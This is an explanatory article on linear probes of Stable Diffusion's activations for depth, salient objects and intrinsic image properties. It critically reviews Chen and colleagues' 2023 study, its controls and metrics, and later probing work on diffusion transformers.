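# Linear probes for depth, salience and intrinsic image properties in latent diffusion models

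## Stable Diffusion, its activations and the scene properties tested

A latent diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, working on a small compressed code of the image instead of its pixels. The research group CompVis in Munich released Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, in August 2022 with the companies Runway and Stability AI, after training it on images and their captions. The training data included no depth maps, 3D models or positions of light sources. Even so, its images tend to show consistent scenes, where a car hides part of the road behind it and the floor of a room runs back to the far wall. Since 2023, researchers have looked inside the network for something like a map of the scene that it computes while generating an image.

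Most of the evidence comes from two methods. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, fitted to predict a property such as depth while the network stays frozen. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) used probes to look for depth and for the division between main object and background. A low-rank adapter is a small correction to the network's weights, trained here so that the network outputs a map of the scene instead of a picture. *Generative Models* (Du, Kolkin and colleagues, 2023) used adapters for depth, surface normals, albedo and shading. Both studies worked on versions of Stable Diffusion that are now old. Many newer generators use a diffusion transformer, which keeps all image patches at one resolution throughout.

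### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1 has three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and an autoencoder, which acts last in generation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained the autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses pictures and a decoder that restores them. They then trained a generator on the compressed codes, or latents. They did this to reduce computation, because most bits of a digital image encode detail that no viewer notices, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of it. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture eightfold and keeps four numbers per position. A 512×512 colour picture of 786,432 numbers becomes a latent of 64×64×4, or 16,384 numbers.

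To train the U-Net, one takes the latent of a training picture and spoils it by a known amount. The recipe goes back to Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is Gaussian noise of the same size, and zₜ is their mixture at noise timestep t. ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the proportions of the mixture. It is the product of the factors (1 − β) for all timesteps up to t, where each β is the small share of noise that one timestep adds, so ᾱₜ falls as t rises. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the values for Stable Diffusion, in which β rises from 0.00085 to 0.012 over 1,000 timesteps.

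The U-Net takes zₜ, t and the encoded caption as input and outputs ε̂, an estimate of the noise ε. Training minimizes only the squared difference between ε and ε̂, with no term for depth or lighting.

Predicting the noise also predicts the picture, because the mixing formula can be solved for the clean latent. If one entry of the clean latent is 1.0 with weight 0.27, and its noise is −0.5 with weight 0.96, the mixture is 0.27 − 0.48 = −0.21. When the network correctly predicts −0.5, solving for the clean entry gives (−0.21 + 0.48) / 0.27 = 1.0. This calculation multiplies any error in the predicted noise by 0.96 / 0.27, or about 3.6. At the noisiest timestep the factor is nearly 15, which is why a single pass from pure noise gives a poor picture and samplers work in steps.

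To generate a picture, the program draws a 64×64×4 block of random numbers instead of starting from a z₀, and treats the block as a latent at the highest noise level. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The U-Net predicts the noise, a routine called the sampler or scheduler removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net with a lower t. Ho and colleagues used a thousand passes per picture, and Chen and colleagues used 15. After the last pass, the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

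Users normally apply classifier-free guidance, which runs the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt or one describing unwanted content, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Lin and colleagues multiply this difference by 7.5.

The linear multistep sampler that Chen and colleagues chose adds no noise during sampling, unlike the sampler of Ho and colleagues, which adds fresh noise after every pass but the last. The prompt and starting latent together therefore determine the final image, so researchers can change something midway, rerun the sampler, and attribute any difference in the result to that change. They can view an unfinished image by decoding either the current latent, with its remaining noise, or the clean latent implied by the current noise estimate. The second looks much smoother at the same step, so a claim that an image is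 still unrecognisable at some step depends on which of the two the viewer saw.

### Two ways of counting time

Studies of these models use t for two measures of time that run in opposite directions. For Chen and colleagues, t is the sampling step, where 1 is the first pass, on pure noise, and 15 is the last. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) add noise to a photograph's latent with the formula above and run the U-Net once. Their t is the noise timestep, where a larger number means more noise. From here on, t means only the noise timestep.

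The table converts one count into the other for a run of 15 steps, assuming that the steps are evenly spaced across the 1,000 timesteps (numbered 0 to 999 in the software). Even spacing is the default in a common implementation of that sampler, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *LMSDiscreteScheduler*. The weights follow from the schedule.

| Sampling step | Noise timestep t | Weight of the clean latent | Weight of the noise |
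|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 928 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 714 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 285 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Signal and noise are equal near t = 357, at about step 10. The timesteps that worked best for Zhan and colleagues all lie between 20 and 360, so they fall in roughly the last third of a 15-step run. Their t = 60 is therefore late in generation.

At the noisiest timestep, shown in the first row of the table, the training input still contains about 7% of the clean latent, which is enough to reveal the average of each channel. Lin and colleagues showed that the U-Net learns to rely on this information. Generation starts from pure noise, whose average is always near zero, so the model produces images of medium brightness even for the prompt "Solid black background". The weights in the table therefore describe training inputs exactly but generation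 only approximately, because the latent at step 1 of generation contains no part of an image, while a photograph with added noise does.

### Where the activations sit

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes at one position of the image for one input. The U-Net's layers work at different resolutions. The first half of the network shrinks the map from 64×64 positions to 8×8, and the second half enlarges it again. Convolutional layers mix each position with its neighbours. Attention layers can mix positions at any distance by computing softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each position has a query (a row of Q), which the layer compares with a set of keys (the rows of K). The better a key matches, the more weight the corresponding value (a row of V) gets in the result. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and d is the length of a query. In cross-attention the keys and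 values come from the prompt, which is how the prompt influences the image. In self-attention they come from the image itself.

Chen and colleagues concentrated on the 16 self-attention layers. The last column follows from dividing 512 pixels by the width of the grid.

| Part of the U-Net | Self-attention layers | Grid of positions | Numbers per position | Image patch per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
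| Encoder 1 | 2 | 64×64 | 320 | 8×8 pixels |
| Encoder 2 | 2 | 32×32 | 640 | 16×16 pixels |
| Encoder 3 | 2 | 16×16 | 1,280 | 32×32 pixels |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 8×8 | 1,280 | 64×64 pixels |
| Decoder 2 | 3 | 16×16 | 1,280 | 32×32 pixels |
| Decoder 3 | 3 | 32×32 | 640 | 16×16 pixels |
| Decoder 4 | 3 | 64×64 | 320 | 8×8 pixels |

Encoder 4 and Decoder 1 contain no self-attention. "Encoder" and "decoder" here mean the two halves of the U-Net, not those of the autoencoder. Chen and colleagues number the decoder blocks from the bottleneck outwards, while Zhan and colleagues number them from the output inwards, so the block Zhan and colleagues call D3 is Decoder 2 in the table.

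Each position in a 16×16 layer corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels, but its activation also contains information that self-attention has brought in from the rest of the image. This context helps in estimating depth, because a patch of plain wall on its own gives no clue to how far away the wall is. One such layer has 327,680 numbers for a single picture, twenty times as many as the latent, so an extensive search through them can find patterns that are due to chance.

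### Depth, salience and intrinsic images

In *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978) proposed that a vision system should first compute a set of "Intrinsic Images" aligned with the photograph, one each for distance, surface orientation, reflectance and incident illumination. More recently, Du and colleagues have applied the term to depth, surface normals, albedo and shading, a slightly different list.

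Depth is the distance from the viewpoint to whatever is visible at a pixel. The depth maps in the probing work usually show relative inverse depth, which is proportional to 1 divided by the distance. Points at 2, 4 and 20 metres, for example, get values in the proportion 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.05. Near points therefore have high values, while distant points all have similar values close to zero. "Relative" means that the scale is unknown. Doubling every distance leaves the map the same, so it gives the order and proportions of the distances but not their values in metres.

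A surface normal is a vector of length 1, with three components, that gives the direction a surface faces. Barrow and Tenenbaum noted that the map of normals is essentially the gradient of the distance map, so the two are partly redundant. But a probe that reads one position at a time cannot derive normals from distance, because taking a gradient requires comparing neighbouring positions. It can recover normals only if the activations at each position already encode them.

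Albedo is the colour a surface has of itself, apart from how it is lit. Shading is the pattern of light and dark that lighting and surface shape produce. For a perfectly matte surface under a single small lamp, Barrow and Tenenbaum wrote the brightness of an image point as L = I · R · cos i, with I the strength of the light, R the reflectance and i the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal. R is the albedo, and I · cos i is what people now call shading, which gives

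image = albedo × shading

Suppose a pixel on an orange cushion has albedo (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) in red, green and blue. If a lamp of strength 1 lights it at 60 degrees from the surface normal, the shading is cos 60° = 0.5, and the pixel's value is albedo times shading, or (0.4, 0.2, 0.1). A darker cushion with albedo (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) that faces the lamp squarely has a shading of 1 and gives the same pixel. Because infinitely many pairs of albedo and shading give this value, any method that separates the two must assume something about what scenes are usually like. Barrow and Tenenbaum suggested looking at a patch of painted wall through a tube. Without the edges of the wall in view, it is hard to tell uneven light on a flat surface from a surface that curves away.

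Salience describes how people look at a picture, whereas the other properties describe the scene. It separates the object that draws the eye from its background. Chen and colleagues treated it as a coarse, two-valued form of depth, thinking of photographs in which a sharp subject stands in front of a blurred background. Salient objects are often close to the camera, but the nearest thing in a picture may be an empty stretch of floor that doesn't draw the eye.

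### The linear probe

At each position, a linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With a toy activation of three numbers, (0.2, 1.0, −0.5), and weights (1, 0.5, −0.4), the predicted depth is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. A real probe on a 16×16 layer has 1,280 weights for depth and twice that for salience, because it computes separate scores for "object" and "background" and picks the higher one. The same weights apply to every position in every image, so the probe cannot just memorise that objects tend to be in the middle. The probe produces a 16×16 map, which the researcher smoothly enlarges to 512×512 to compare with the correct answer. Zhan and colleagues also used a linear classifier, but applied it to pairs of regions. Their classifier takes the difference between the average activations of two regions and makes a yes-or-no prediction,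 such as whether the first is farther away than the second.

The probe is deliberately simple. A large enough network can estimate depth from an ordinary photograph, so a powerful probe might do the estimation itself. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, that is mostly because of what the layer already represents.

Generated images have no physical scene to measure, so researchers use pseudo-labels, which are training targets produced by another model. Chen and colleagues used the models MiDaS for depth and TRACER for salience. Du and colleagues also used existing predictors for all four of their properties. A depth probe evaluated this way scores higher when it agrees with MiDaS, even where MiDaS is wrong. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by using photographs with sensor readings or human annotations.

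A probe with hundreds of adjustable weights may do well by fitting a chance pattern. The usual check is to fit the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does badly there, the trained network does contain the information. But the network may not use that information, since an activation could track depth only as a by-product of other computations that shape the picture. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activations during generation and seeing whether the picture changes to match. A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the property may be present in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover, as Zhan and colleagues point out.

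### Measures of success

| Measure | What it computes | Example | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | Twice the overlap of two regions, divided by the sum of their sizes | 100 predicted pixels, 140 in the label, 90 in common: 180 / 240 = 0.75 | Higher, up to 1 |
| RMSE (root mean square error) | Square root of the average squared error | Errors of 0.1 and 0.7: √((0.01 + 0.49) / 2) = 0.5 | Lower |
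| AbsRel (absolute relative error) | Average error as a share of the true depth | 2.2 m for 2 m, and 9 m for 10 m: (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1 | Lower |
| Mean angular error | Average angle between predicted and true normals | Normals off by 10° and 30°: 20° | Lower |
| ROC AUC | Chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case | "Yes" scores 0.9 and 0.4, "no" scores 0.6 and 0.1: 3 of 4 pairs in order, 0.75 | Higher; guessing gives 0.5 |

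Dice does not count correctly labelled background, so a probe cannot score well on a small object just by labelling the empty scene around it correctly. RMSE weights large errors more heavily than small ones and is in the units of the map. An RMSE of 0.5 on relative inverse depth does not mean half a metre, and comparing it with an RMSE from a study whose depth maps have a different scale is not very informative. AbsRel has no units, but computing it for a relative map requires first scaling and shifting the map to fit the true distances. Zhan and colleagues chose ROC AUC because it does not depend on the threshold between yes and no. They report it as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50.

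## Linear probes for depth and salient objects

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion computes a scene layout while it generates a picture. For each of many pictures, they collected the activations from every generation step and a map of the correct layout. They then fitted several hundred small probes and compared them with the same probes on an untrained network.

### The pictures and their labels

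Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 15 sampling steps and a different prompt and starting noise for each. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics v2, a collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion's developers had also used to fine-tune the model.

Two existing models supplied the labels. TRACER (Lee, Shin and Han, *TRACER*, 2021) was designed to outline the most eye-catching object in a photograph. It combines edge detail from its early layers with information about what the object is from its later ones. MiDaS estimates depth from a single picture. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues trained it on a mixture of datasets whose depth values had different units and ranges (*Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, 2019). Some of the training data came from 3D films, according to *MiDaS v3.1* (2023), a report on a later version. Because the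 datasets' units and ranges differed, MiDaS predicts inverse depth with an unknown scale and zero point, so adding a constant to a whole map doesn't make it less correct.

Both models took the finished picture as input, so a probe on the activations from step 3 had to predict the depth map of a picture that would not be finished until step 15.

Chen and colleagues looked through the 1,000 pictures by hand and removed those with sexual or violent content, those with corrupted or distorted objects (about 10% of the total), and those to which depth hardly applies, such as black-and-white comic art. They also dropped every picture in which TRACER found no salient object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures to train the probes and 371 to test them. Testing on more examples than one trains on is unusual and makes the task harder for the probe.

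### One probe for each layer and step

Both kinds of probe take as input the grid of activations that one self-attention layer produces at one sampling step. With a for this grid, W for the weights of the probe and Interp for the enlargement to 512×512 pixels, the formulas are:

salience = softmax(Interp(W · a))

depth = Interp(W · a)

The weight matrix W has one row for depth and two for salience, one for each class. Softmax turns the two salience scores into probabilities, and the probe assigns each pixel to the more probable class.

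The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 12 and 10. The salience probe therefore depends on a single direction in activation space, just like the depth probe, although it has twice as many weights. On their project page, Chen and colleagues describe fitting a probe as searching for the axis that best aligns with the property.

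The salience formula enlarges the scores before applying the softmax, so the outline of an object can be finer than the grid. Suppose the object score exceeds the background score by 3 at one grid position and falls short of it by 1 at the next. Enlarging the scores first puts the object's border three quarters of the way from the first position to the second, where the difference crosses zero. This probably helps explain why the predicted masks picked out people's limbs and chair legs, even though each grid position stood for a patch 16 pixels wide.

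Chen and colleagues fitted the salience probe by minimizing the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct class. The loss for a pixel is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. For depth they used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. If the switch happens at an error of 1, an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.125, and an error of 3 gives 2.5, compared with 4.5 for half the squared error. A few badly wrong patches in the MiDaS maps therefore have less influence on the probe's weights than they would with a squared loss.

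Each of the 16 self-attention layers had a separate probe at each of the 15 steps, making 240 probes for each property and 480 in all. All the probes were trained with the same number of epochs, optimization algorithm and learning rate, so that no layer could score higher just because its probe was better tuned.

How easily could such a probe succeed by chance? At a 16×16 layer the depth probe has 1,280 weights, and the 246 training pictures provide 246 × 256 = 62,976 positions, about 49 for every weight. The ratio differs a great deal between layers:

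| Grid of the layer | Weights for depth | Training positions | Positions per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 320 | 1,007,616 | 3,149 |
| 32×32 | 640 | 251,904 | 394 |
| 16×16 | 1,280 | 62,976 | 49 |
| 8×8 | 1,280 | 15,744 | 12 |

These ratios overstate how much independent data the probes have. Neighbouring positions in a picture have similar activations and similar depths, so 256 positions from one wall and one floor provide much less information than 256 independent examples. If each picture counted as one example, there would be 246 examples for 1,280 weights, and a probe could fit any labels. The effective number of examples is somewhere between the number of pictures and the number of positions, and is hard to estimate. Testing on 371 other pictures gets around the problem, because weights that fit only a coincidence in the 246 training pictures will do badly on them.

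### Accuracy at the last step

At step 15, probes on the self-attention layers in the decoder half of the U-Net reached an average Dice coefficient of 0.85 for salience and an average RMSE of 0.47 for depth. They had reached most of that accuracy by step 5. A figure caption in the same paper gives the depth error as 0.50. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the choice of layers. The three layers of Decoder 2 have errors of 0.474, 0.485 and 0.522, which average 0.49.

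The RMSE is harder to interpret than the Dice score because Chen and colleagues do not state how they scaled the depth maps. If they scaled them to a standard deviation of 1, a probe that predicted the average depth everywhere would have an RMSE of 1. An RMSE of 0.47 would then mean that the probe accounts for 78% of the variance in depth (1 − 0.47²). This scaling is a guess, but it is consistent with the worst depth errors in the study, which are just below 1.

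Correlations avoid this problem because they do not depend on the scale. *From Pixels to Pictures*, an undated student report by Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, repeated the experiment on the same version of Stable Diffusion, again with 617 pictures and with labels from TRACER and MiDaS. Each probe was trained for 30 epochs. The salience probe also reached a Dice of 0.85. For depth, the rank correlation between prediction and label was 0.71, while the linear correlation was 0.74 according to the report's table and 0.84 according to its text. The square of the linear correlation is the share of variation the two maps have in common, so the probe captured either 55% or 71% of it. With either figure, the probe gets the broad arrangement of near and far right but misses a good part of the rest.

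This replication confirms that the procedure works when other researchers use it. It is weaker evidence about anything else because it used the same model, the same labelling models and the same number of images.

Kulkarni and colleagues also fitted a linear probe for shading, using labels from a model that splits a picture into albedo and shading. The rank correlation was 0.62 and the linear correlation 0.64, both lower than for depth. They report no comparison with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the shading score comes from the picture's brightness, which any network given the picture would pass along.

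### The comparison with random weights

Chen and colleagues fitted the same depth and salience probes on a copy of the U-Net with random weights. At the last denoising step, the best results were a Dice of 0.30 for salience and an RMSE of 0.95 for depth. They compared the random network's best layer with the trained network's average across layers, so the choice of layers does not exaggerate the gap.

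The test images already guard against overfitting, and the random network checks whether the architecture alone could explain the probe's accuracy. A U-Net with random weights still passes the latent through 16 self-attention layers and produces as many numbers at each position as the trained network. If a probe could read depth from any sufficiently large random transformation of the latent, it would have done well on the random network too.

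The strength of this check depends on which latents the random network received, and the paper doesn't specify this. If Chen and colleagues fed it the trained model's latents, then its input at step 15 was a nearly finished picture, and the probe's failure shows that training made depth readable. But if the random network ran all 15 steps by itself, it never produced a picture, so its activations had nothing to do with the labels and any probe would have failed. The comparison would then show only that a probe can't predict a picture's depth without access to the picture.

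The Dice of 0.30 is also a weak baseline. A rule that labels every pixel "object" scores 2 × 30 / (100 + 30) = 0.46 on a picture in which the object covers 30% of the area, and it beats 0.30 whenever the object covers more than about 18%. The random-weight probe can do worse than this because it is trained to minimize cross-entropy. If it cannot tell the two classes apart and background is more common, it minimizes the loss by labeling nearly every pixel as background, which gives a Dice close to zero. The average of all training masks would be a better baseline, since salient objects are often near the middle, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. They consider it unlikely that the probes memorized locations, and a score of 0.85 across people, vehicles, furniture and animals would indeed be hard to reach with one fixed blob. For depth, the average map could be harder to beat, because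 the floor is nearly always near and at the bottom.

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested many vision networks on surface normals and found that some captured little beyond coarse rules, such as that floors point up. In their depth test, Stable Diffusion's maps showed details as small as a cow's ear, and it was not among the weak networks.

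Another kind of control replaces the activations with random vectors. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) trained linear probes for a segmentation task on either the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 or random Gaussian vectors of the same length. It scored them by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. At the layers with 320 numbers per position, probes on the real activations reached between 0.36 and 0.65 within 30 training steps, while those on the random vectors stayed near 0.08. The probes were trained and scored on the same sample, so it was essential to check how much they could memorize. Gaussian vectors contain no information about the picture, so this control measures only how much a probe can fit through its own flexibility. A network with random weights that receives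 real latents is a more demanding comparison, because its activations retain some information about the picture.

Neither control can distinguish knowledge of scenes from generally good visual features. The trained autoencoder also has a self-attention layer, and a probe on that layer reached a Dice score of 0.71 at the last step, far higher than a probe on the random U-Net.

### The effect of filtering and of the test set

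Chen and colleagues excluded 383 of the 1,000 pictures before probing. About 100 of these were corrupted, and they do not report how many of the other 280 or so were excluded for each of the remaining reasons. They selected pictures by content, not by how well a probe did on them, so the selection was not circular, but the result covers only the kinds of pictures they kept.

Every remaining picture contains a salient object, so the test would not penalize a probe that detects an object in an empty landscape. The study also removed corrupted pictures, with good reason, since MiDaS and TRACER learned from natural images and their labels for a garbled picture would be unreliable. As a result, the accuracy figures describe only pictures in which generation went well, although the garbled ones are those whose internal representations one would most like to examine. For example, if a chair comes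 out with its legs in impossible places, the study cannot determine whether the internal depth map is just as impossible or whether it is coherent and the fault arises in later layers.

If the Dice scores of single pictures had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over the 371 test pictures would have a standard error of 0.2/√371, or about 0.01, and sampling error could not explain a gap between 0.85 and 0.30. But the test set is too small to break the results down by type of scene. It may contain only a handful of pictures with mirrors, glass or steep views from above, and a probe could fail on all of these without much effect on the average.

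The origin of the pictures matters more. The prompts come from the collection used in fine-tuning, so some pictures may closely resemble training images, and Chen and colleagues did not test prompts from elsewhere. The model also generated all the pictures, so the probe's inputs are the same activations that go on to produce the picture and thereby the label. This is the right way to test whether the network represents the scene it is generating, but it does not show whether the same probe weights would work on a scene the model did not generate, such as a photograph.

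### Which layers work best

Chen and colleagues focused on self-attention because vision transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers, had outperformed convolutional networks at estimating depth. In a preliminary comparison, they also probed the U-Net's convolutional layers and found them generally weaker for both depth and salient objects. These layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8×8.

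They explain this by saying that judging depth requires global context, which self-attention provides. A 3×3 convolution covers 24×24 pixels of the final picture when the grid is 64×64, and 192×192 when it is 8×8. The explanation is plausible but cannot be complete, because the two kinds of layer alternate inside the U-Net. Most convolutional layers therefore receive input that self-attention has already mixed across the picture. Global information must have reached them, yet a linear probe recovered less of it there.

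Within self-attention, the decoder half of the U-Net gave better results than the encoder half in the early steps. At the last step the advantage is smaller. Chen and colleagues list the depth errors for six layers, each with and without an extra smoothness penalty in the loss:

| Layer | Grid | RMSE | RMSE with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 3, layer 1 | 16×16 | 0.559 | 0.583 |
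| Encoder 3, layer 2 | 16×16 | 0.519 | 0.545 |
| Bottleneck | 8×8 | 0.594 | 0.639 |
| Decoder 2, layer 1 | 16×16 | 0.474 | 0.501 |
| Decoder 2, layer 2 | 16×16 | 0.485 | 0.511 |
| Decoder 2, layer 3 | 16×16 | 0.522 | 0.543 |

Probes perform best on the layers just after the bottleneck. They perform as well on the second layer of Encoder 3 as on the third layer of Decoder 2, so a layer's rank does not depend only on whether it is in the encoder or the decoder.

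The smoothness penalty made all of these probes worse. Researchers often add such a penalty when training depth estimators because neighbouring pixels usually have similar depths. On a 16×16 grid, however, each position represents a patch 32 pixels wide. One patch may lie on a chair and the next on a wall three metres behind it, so the correct depth changes abruptly, but the penalty pushes the probe to smooth out that change. The penalty did the most harm at the bottleneck, where each patch is 64 pixels wide.

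Grid size also complicates the comparison between layers. The bottleneck has the highest error in the table, but an 8×8 map cannot follow the outline of a chair even if all 64 values are correct. Its error therefore reflects both the coarseness of the grid and any depth information the activations lack. One could separate the two by shrinking the MiDaS map to 8×8, enlarging it again and measuring the resulting error. Chen and colleagues do not report this measurement.

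Other results suggest that grid size matters. Kulkarni and colleagues obtained their best scores at the first layer of Decoder 4, which has a 64×64 grid and only 320 numbers per position. A coarser grid works better when the task requires one label per image instead of a map. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) used linear probes to compare the decoder layers of a diffusion U-Net for classifying plankton. Accuracy was highest at a 16×16 layer and fell in the later, finer ones. The paper attributes this to global context from self-attention together with a compact grid, much as Chen and colleagues did for depth. The middle of the decoder may well hold the most usable summary of a scene, while probes that have to produce sharp maps do better at later layers.

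### Linear and nonlinear probes on later models

Few researchers have repeated the strictly linear test on newer generators. Many studies instead train a small nonlinear network to read depth. *Readout Guidance* (Luo, Darrell and colleagues, 2023) trained depth heads on frozen activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, combining all the decoder layers through several nonlinear stages. *From Image to Video* (2025) uses a transformer that gathers information from the whole grid to predict each depth value. The probe in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) is a shallow network that outputs 3D points and camera positions along with depth. All three studies keep the generator frozen, so their results show that information about depth is present. They are weaker evidence about whether that information is encoded linearly, because the added network can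 compute part of the depth estimate itself.

El Banani and colleagues defend the looser approach. They argue that a good representation should let a straight boundary separate cats from dogs, but that it is unclear why 3D properties should have to be encoded linearly. The choice of depth scale supports their point. Chen and colleagues predicted inverse depth. If a weighted sum gives exactly 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 for points at 2, 4 and 20 metres, no linear rescaling of that sum gives 2, 4 and 20, because the second interval is eight times the first in metres but smaller than the first in inverse depth. Whether a property is encoded linearly therefore depends on the scale used to express it, and a network could fail the linear test for depth in metres but pass it for inverse depth. Chen and colleagues needed only a linear probe for Stable Diffusion, but they note that Kim and colleagues, working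 independently at about the same time, used small nonlinear networks to read depth from a diffusion model that works on pixels.

The closest repeat on a modern architecture is *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Hong and colleagues generated 1,000 videos from prompts in 40 categories using Wan 2.1, a video generator whose denoising network is a diffusion transformer with 30 blocks. They used another model, DiffusionRenderer, to produce pseudo-labels for depth, surface normals and base colour (albedo). They then fitted a single linear layer for each property at each block and step. The loss was squared error for depth and base colour, and the angle between the predicted and labelled directions for normals.

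All three properties were readable in this way. Predictions improved up to somewhere between the 10th and the 20th block and then levelled off, and those for depth and normals got worse at the last block. Predictions of the video's plain colours kept improving to the end. A diffusion transformer has the same grid in every block, so resolution cannot explain this rise and fall, though it might in the U-Net. The layout of the scene does seem easiest to read in the middle of the network, and the last blocks mainly refine appearance.

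The rise and fall may not be a fixed property of such networks. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) confirms the pattern for activations tested on standard vision tasks, and traces it largely to what the network predicts. Stable Diffusion 1 predicts the noise, while other generators predict the clean image or a combination of the two. A ranking of layers from one generator is therefore only a starting point for searching another.

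Hong and colleagues also compared a linear layer with a decoder that had several convolutional layers, to measure how much a linear readout misses. A fifth of the way through generation, the linear layer had a mean squared error of 0.033 for depth and 0.013 for surface normals, compared with 0.024 and 0.011 for the larger decoder. The linear layer could therefore recover most of what the larger decoder could, though the gap for depth is not trivial. The linear layer's root mean squared error for depth, 0.18, can't be compared with the 0.47 of Chen and colleagues because the depth maps are scaled differently.

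Hong and colleagues extend linear probing from depth to surface normals and albedo, on an architecture very different from the one probed in 2023. They report no test on random weights and did not probe for salience.

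## When depth and salience become readable during generation

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from the last sampling step, when the picture is almost finished. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each of the 15 steps, so their results also show when depth and salience become readable. For both properties, accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. Between steps 5 and 15, the average Dice for salience rose only from 0.84 to 0.85, and the RMSE for depth fell from 0.53 to 0.47. The random network's depth error was 0.95, so by step 5 the depth probes had already achieved 88% of their eventual improvement over it.

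The activations could still change after the accuracy plateaus. The direction that encodes depth could shift from step to step without affecting the accuracy curve. Chen and colleagues do not report whether a probe fitted at step 5 still works at step 15.

In one of Chen and colleagues' example pictures, the probe outlines the salient object as early as step 2. In another, of a hotel room, it shows the room's layout by step 5. They also decoded the partly denoised latents into pictures and ran TRACER and MiDaS on them. TRACER could not find the object in the noisy pictures, and MiDaS failed until step 11. These failures are unsurprising because the clean latent only begins to outweigh the noise at about step 10.

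### The comparison with the autoencoder

The U-Net receives the latent as input, so the layout might already be readable in the latent. To check this, Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe on the autoencoder's self-attention layer, using latents from the same steps.

| Sampling step | Network probed | Salience (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | U-Net | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.96 |
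| 15 | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 15 | Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.84 |

At step 5, probes on the autoencoder predict depth no better than probes on the random U-Net did. The trained U-Net therefore does more than pass along a layout that was already easy to read. Its only inputs are the latent, the prompt and the timestep, so any layout information in its activations must come from them. The U-Net converts this information into a form that a linear probe can read.

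The gap at step 5 probably overstates the difference between the two networks. The autoencoder was trained to compress clean pictures, so a very noisy latent is unlike anything in its training data, whereas the U-Net was trained on every noise level. The U-Net also receives the prompt, and the words "hotel room" alone make it likely that the floor is near and at the bottom, with a wall at the back. Chen and colleagues do not isolate how much a probe could predict from the prompt alone. One could generate several pictures from the same prompt and test whether the probe's prediction for each picture matches that picture's depth map better than it matches the others.

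The comparison is fairer at step 15 because the latent is nearly clean by then. The autoencoder's Dice rises to 0.71, but its depth error only falls to 0.84. Features that compress an image seem to be enough to separate many objects from their backgrounds, but not to estimate distance. The depth result is therefore better evidence that the U-Net computes something about the scene than the salience result is.

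### The network's own estimate of the finished picture

Chen and colleagues conclude that depth develops while the decoded image still looks extremely noisy to a person. That is true of the images they decoded, but those images show the latent with its remaining noise. The alternative is to decode the clean latent that the predicted noise ε̂ implies, which follows from the mixing formula:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

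The autoencoder can decode ẑ₀ into a picture without another pass through the U-Net.

This estimated picture would be a fairer baseline because it comes from the same pass as the probe's input activations. If MiDaS could recover the right depth map from the estimate at step 5, the probe would still show that depth is linearly readable inside the network at that step, but the claim that depth appears before a viewer could see it would be wrong. Running MiDaS on the noisy latent cannot rule this out, because that latent does not include what the U-Net computes about the picture at that step.

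Generation looks very different depending on whether one views the noisy latents or the clean estimates. Wang and Vastola (2023) note in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* that a sequence of noisy latents looks like a finished picture emerging from behind the noise. A sequence of clean estimates starts with a rough outline and fills in details later. This is because the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy input, so details that differ between those pictures blur away.

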